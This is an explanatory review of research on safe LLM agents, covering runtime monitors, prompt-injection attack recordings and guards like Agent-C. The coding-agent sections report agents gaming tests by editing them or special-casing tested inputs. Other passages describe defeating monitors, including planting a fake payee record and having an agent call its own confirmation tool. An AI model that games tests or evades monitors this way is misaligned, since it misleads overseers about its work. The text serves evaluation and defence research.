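*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and divided the work into specification, verification and enforcement. Specification remains a weak point. On one benchmark, language models translated only 25% to 34% of planning problems correctly. Verification checks an agent's plan before, during or after the run, using methods such as model checking and theorem proving. Enforcement blocks or changes actions that break a rule, most often through a monitor that watches the agent as it runs.

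The survey's main measure is the safe success rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking the specification. This rate can be low even when a guard blocks most unsafe actions. In one study of customer-service agents, a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call this loss the "verifier tax". The evidence for it comes from that study alone, and they give the lowest certainty rating to the evidence for seven of their nine main claims.

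### Checking recorded attacks

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested how well temporal formulas detect attacks in existing recordings of agent runs. They replayed the recordings through MonPoly, a program that checks traces against MFOTL formulas. One collection, AgentDojo, contains runs in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent reads, such as an email. Another, STAC, contains attacks in which every tool call but the last looks harmless.

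Five general formulas each require approval before one class of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or setting. A script assigned tools to these classes by searching their names for words such as "delete".

| Recorded runs | Number | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks on GPT-4o | 1,931 | 70.1% |
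| AgentDojo, ordinary GPT-4o runs | 123 | 29.3% |
| STAC, attacks | 483 | 71.8% |
| R-Judge, unsafe records | 301 | 23.6% |
| R-Judge, safe records | 270 | 16.3% |

The formulas did poorly on R-Judge, a third collection, because most of its unsafe records are unsafe due to what the text says, such as bad advice. STAC has no ordinary runs, so there is no false-alarm rate to compare with its 71.8%.

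The AgentDojo result depends little on temporal logic, because none of its runs contains an approval. G (risky → O approved) therefore gives the same verdict on every run as G ¬risky, which forbids risky actions. The vacuity check described earlier would reveal this equivalence by replacing *approved* with "false". In the banking tasks, the formulas flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of ordinary runs, because those tasks routinely involve moving money.

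Three independent or separately verified programs flagged the same 347 STAC attacks as the researchers' own checker. This makes a mistake in the checking unlikely, but all four programs read the same simplified log, so any mistake in the log would affect them all. The script that wrote these logs did contain mistakes at first. It searched for "ack" to detect acknowledgements, which also matched the names of unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack. Correcting this and a similar error raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%.

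### Using the history in the trace

A more specific formula flags only transfers to a payee who has not appeared as a sender or recipient in account data earlier in the trace, rather than every transfer. On the GPT-4o banking runs, this reduced false alarms from 11 to 6 of the 25 ordinary runs, but detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. Across all the recorded models, it removed 75 false alarms in 700 ordinary banking runs. The false-alarm rate is still too high for automatic blocking. At the GPT-4o rates, if one run in 1,000 were an attack, about one alarm in 340 would be real.

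The attacker can also write in the trace. When Kekatos and colleagues added one line that listed the attacker's account in the format of an ordinary bank record, 94% of the banking runs that had been flagged passed the check. They then changed the formula to accept a payee only if the name came from the result of a lookup the agent itself had made. All the planted lines stopped working, and no other verdict changed. The two formulas give the same verdicts on the original recordings, so a test without an attacker could not have shown which was better. An attacker who controls the lookup tool could still defeat the new formula.

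Other rules were impossible to test because the recordings lacked the necessary facts. AgentDojo's user sends one message at the start, so cannot approve what the agent later proposes. Only 3 of the 483 STAC attacks contain an approval before the harmful step. τ-bench is a set of customer-service tasks whose rules require the agent to ask before making a change, and 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs contain the user's permission before one. But τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so it cannot be used to measure a detection rate.

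None of the three attack collections records the time of each call, so the researchers wrote their own logs to demonstrate time limits. In these logs, the same data export passes the check 12 hours after the user consents but fails it 48 hours after. They conclude that the value of formal checking depends as much on what the trace records as on what the logic can express. They propose recording twelve fields for every event, including its time, the source of its data, any approval it relies on, and the state before and after.

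### Blocking a call before it runs

In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a formula raised an alarm before the final harmful call, so a guard might have acted in time. But some of those early alarms may have come from ordinary steps in the user's own task.

Kamath and colleagues built a guard called Agent-C, which checks every tool call before it runs:

1. The language model proposes a call.
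2. Agent-C adds the call to the trace and looks up any other facts the rules need, such as the order's owner.
3. A solver determines whether any continuation of this trace could satisfy the specification.
4. If so, the call runs. If not, the model has to propose another, and after a fixed number of failures it receives an error message.

They tested it on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, with another language model playing the customer. "Conformance" is the share of runs that follow the policy. "Safe completion", the same idea as the safe success rate, is the share that both follow the policy and finish the task.

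| Model and tasks | Conformance without Agent-C | Conformance with Agent-C | Safe completion without Agent-C | Safe completion with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 37.7% | 100% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 100% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
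| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |

Agent-C shows that a guard does not have to reduce the number of completed tasks. DynaGuard, which uses a second language model as the judge, raised Qwen3-32B's conformance in the shop to 77.1% but cut its safe completion to 9.6%. In one case that Kamath and colleagues examined, DynaGuard rejected many calls and still let the agent read an order without authentication. But Agent-C improves the stronger models' results only slightly, by less than one task in 50 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the airline tasks. It also slows the agent down. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task takes an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C, compared with 333 without a guard.

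### What 100% conformance covers

The 100% result follows largely from the design, because Agent-C never runs a call that makes the specification impossible to satisfy. Kamath and colleagues prove that every run ending in a state marked "safe" satisfies the specification's formulas. Under a rule such as "close every file you open", Agent-C cannot block the opening, since the agent might close the file later. If the agent stops with the file still open, the run ends in an error state and the proof doesn't apply.

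The formulas also cover only part of the policy. Agent-C's trace contains tool calls, their results and facts from the database, but not the messages to the customer. τ-bench's shop policy forbids the agent from making up information or giving subjective recommendations. An agent could do both in its messages without breaking any formula.

Confirmation is a harder case. The policy requires the customer to agree before the agent cancels an order, so the researchers added a tool that records this agreement, and the formula requires a call to that tool before the cancellation. But the agent makes the call itself, so it can satisfy the formula even if the customer never agreed. In one of the STAC attacks, the agent called a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and then deleted the data. Kekatos and colleagues' formula did not flag the deletion because a confirmation came first.

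A formula can also allow more than the policy it encodes. The shop allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The published formula accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card", so a refund to another customer's card would go through unless the refund tool rejected it.

The score may not reveal such differences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote a set of specifications from the policy text, and Qwen3-8B again scored 100% with them. The published example requires authentication before the agent reads a customer's profile but, unlike the handwritten version, does not require the profile to belong to the authenticated customer. Kamath and colleagues consider both versions correct, although the two permit different behaviour.

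Tests with hostile customers add some evidence. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did what the customer wanted in 29.4% of the 17 shop scenarios. With Agent-C, it never did. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of hostile requests, 17 clean results would rule out only harm rates above about 16%, at 95% confidence. The proof is much stronger evidence than these tests for behaviour the formulas cover, but the tests are nearly the only evidence for other behaviour.

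### When the tests are also the reward

Coding agents raise a different problem, because the same tests can serve as both the specification and the reward. Suppose a coding agent has to repair the delivery robot's route planner, and 20 tests check that the planner chooses the hall on wet floors. Like the policy retrained on 20 falls, the planner could memorise the tested starting positions and still choose the ledge everywhere else. If the developers also train the agent on the test results, the agent receives the full reward for this planner. Comparing the reward with the specification then can't reveal the fault, because both differ from what the developers wanted in the same way.

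*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this behaviour by making tests contradict the written task. For instance, the task might say that a function should return 2, while the altered test expects 3. The researchers told the agents to follow the written task, so any agent that passed had broken its instructions, and nobody had to judge whether it had cheated. GPT-5 passed 76% of these tasks in large software projects but 2.9% of those based on short programming problems. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that handled the tested inputs as special cases.

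Small changes to the set-up had large effects on cheating. On short problems with contradictory tests, clear instructions to stop and report faulty tests cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. In the software projects, allowing agents to hand a faulty task to a person cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but reduced Claude Opus 4.1's much less. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but lowered the agents' scores on ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved those scores, but agents could still write special answers for the tested cases.

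An honest agent cannot pass any of these tasks, so the rates show what agents do when they are stuck. *SpecBench* (2026) uses tasks that an agent can complete honestly. Visible tests check each feature separately, and hidden tests check the same features in combination. The difference between the two pass rates measures how far the agent worked towards the visible tests instead of the task. All the leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but gaps remained, especially for smaller models. Instead of writing a working compiler, one agent produced a 2,900-line program that memorised the test inputs. Honest mistakes in combining features can also cause a gap, so it does not measure cheating alone.

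Other benchmarks give very different rates of reward hacking. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), seven agents worked on data-analysis tasks with planted shortcuts, and judges classed 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. Telling the agents to produce valid results lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) reports rates from 0% to 13.9% across 13 models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had extensive reinforcement learning, had the highest rate, while the related DeepSeek-V3 had a rate of 0.6%. This suggests that reinforcement learning can encourage cheating, but the comparison covers only two models.

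These rates may not carry over to a new task. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 games and found that a model's rate in one setting did not predict its rate in another.

### Three results from the same runs

Cheating can also make an agent's ability hard to measure. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had this problem in June when it tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

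METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate therefore depended on how METR counted the runs in which it detected cheating.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
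| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Changing the rule from failure to success multiplies the estimate by at least 24, whereas the upper end of the first interval is only about 3.5 times its estimate. More runs would narrow the interval, but the evaluator would still have to decide what counts as a success.

Suppose an agent attempts a long task ten times. It succeeds three times and fails three times without cheating, and it cheats in the other four runs. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester discards those four runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The task is therefore beyond the agent's 50% horizon under the first rule, exactly at it under the second, and well within it under the third.

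METR normally counts cheating as failure, which measures how often the agent does the task as asked. This can underestimate what the agent can do, because an agent that cheated might have found an honest solution. Discarding runs with cheating assumes that they would otherwise have succeeded as often as the rest, which is doubtful if agents cheat mainly when they are stuck. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. Counting cheating as success measures the ability to get a passing score by any means.

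METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It concluded from other benchmark results and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### Testing an agent that may exploit the tests

Hidden tests are the simplest protection. A single wet starting position outside the original 20 would expose the memorised route planner, because the test checks which route the planner chooses, whether or not the robot falls. Hidden tests should also combine conditions, such as a wet ledge and a crowded hall. As with retests after a repair, developers should keep hidden tests out of training and replace them after repeated use.

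The tester should check the agent's actions as well as its final code. An agent that changes the tests violates the formula G ¬edit_tests, even if its final code is correct. The formula would not catch the memorised positions, because the task requires editing the planner. Hidden tests catch those, but they would pass an agent that had found and read the hidden test file. A second formula can forbid reading that file, provided the trace records every file access. A log that records only "ran a script" would not show that the script opened the file.

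If a rule depends on what the code means, a person or a language model has to examine the code. Zhong and colleagues tested language-model monitors, which detected 86% to 89% of cheating on short problems but only 42% to 65% in the software projects. If a monitor detects half of all cheating and correctly flags 10% of runs, it misses cheating in about another 10%, and those runs still count as successes.

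Before testing begins, the tester also needs a rule that states which actions make a run invalid, who decides, and how invalid runs count. When testers are deciding whether to release a coding agent, it makes sense to count invalid runs as failures, since the agent did not do the task as asked. When they are testing for a dangerous ability, that rule could hide the ability, so the report should also give the result with cheating counted as success.

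*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that reports also state whether the agent could inspect the tests or the scoring code and whether the behaviour continues after the testers close the loophole. Closing the loophole and rerunning the same tasks takes more work than discarding the invalid runs, but it retests whether the agent can do the tasks without cheating.
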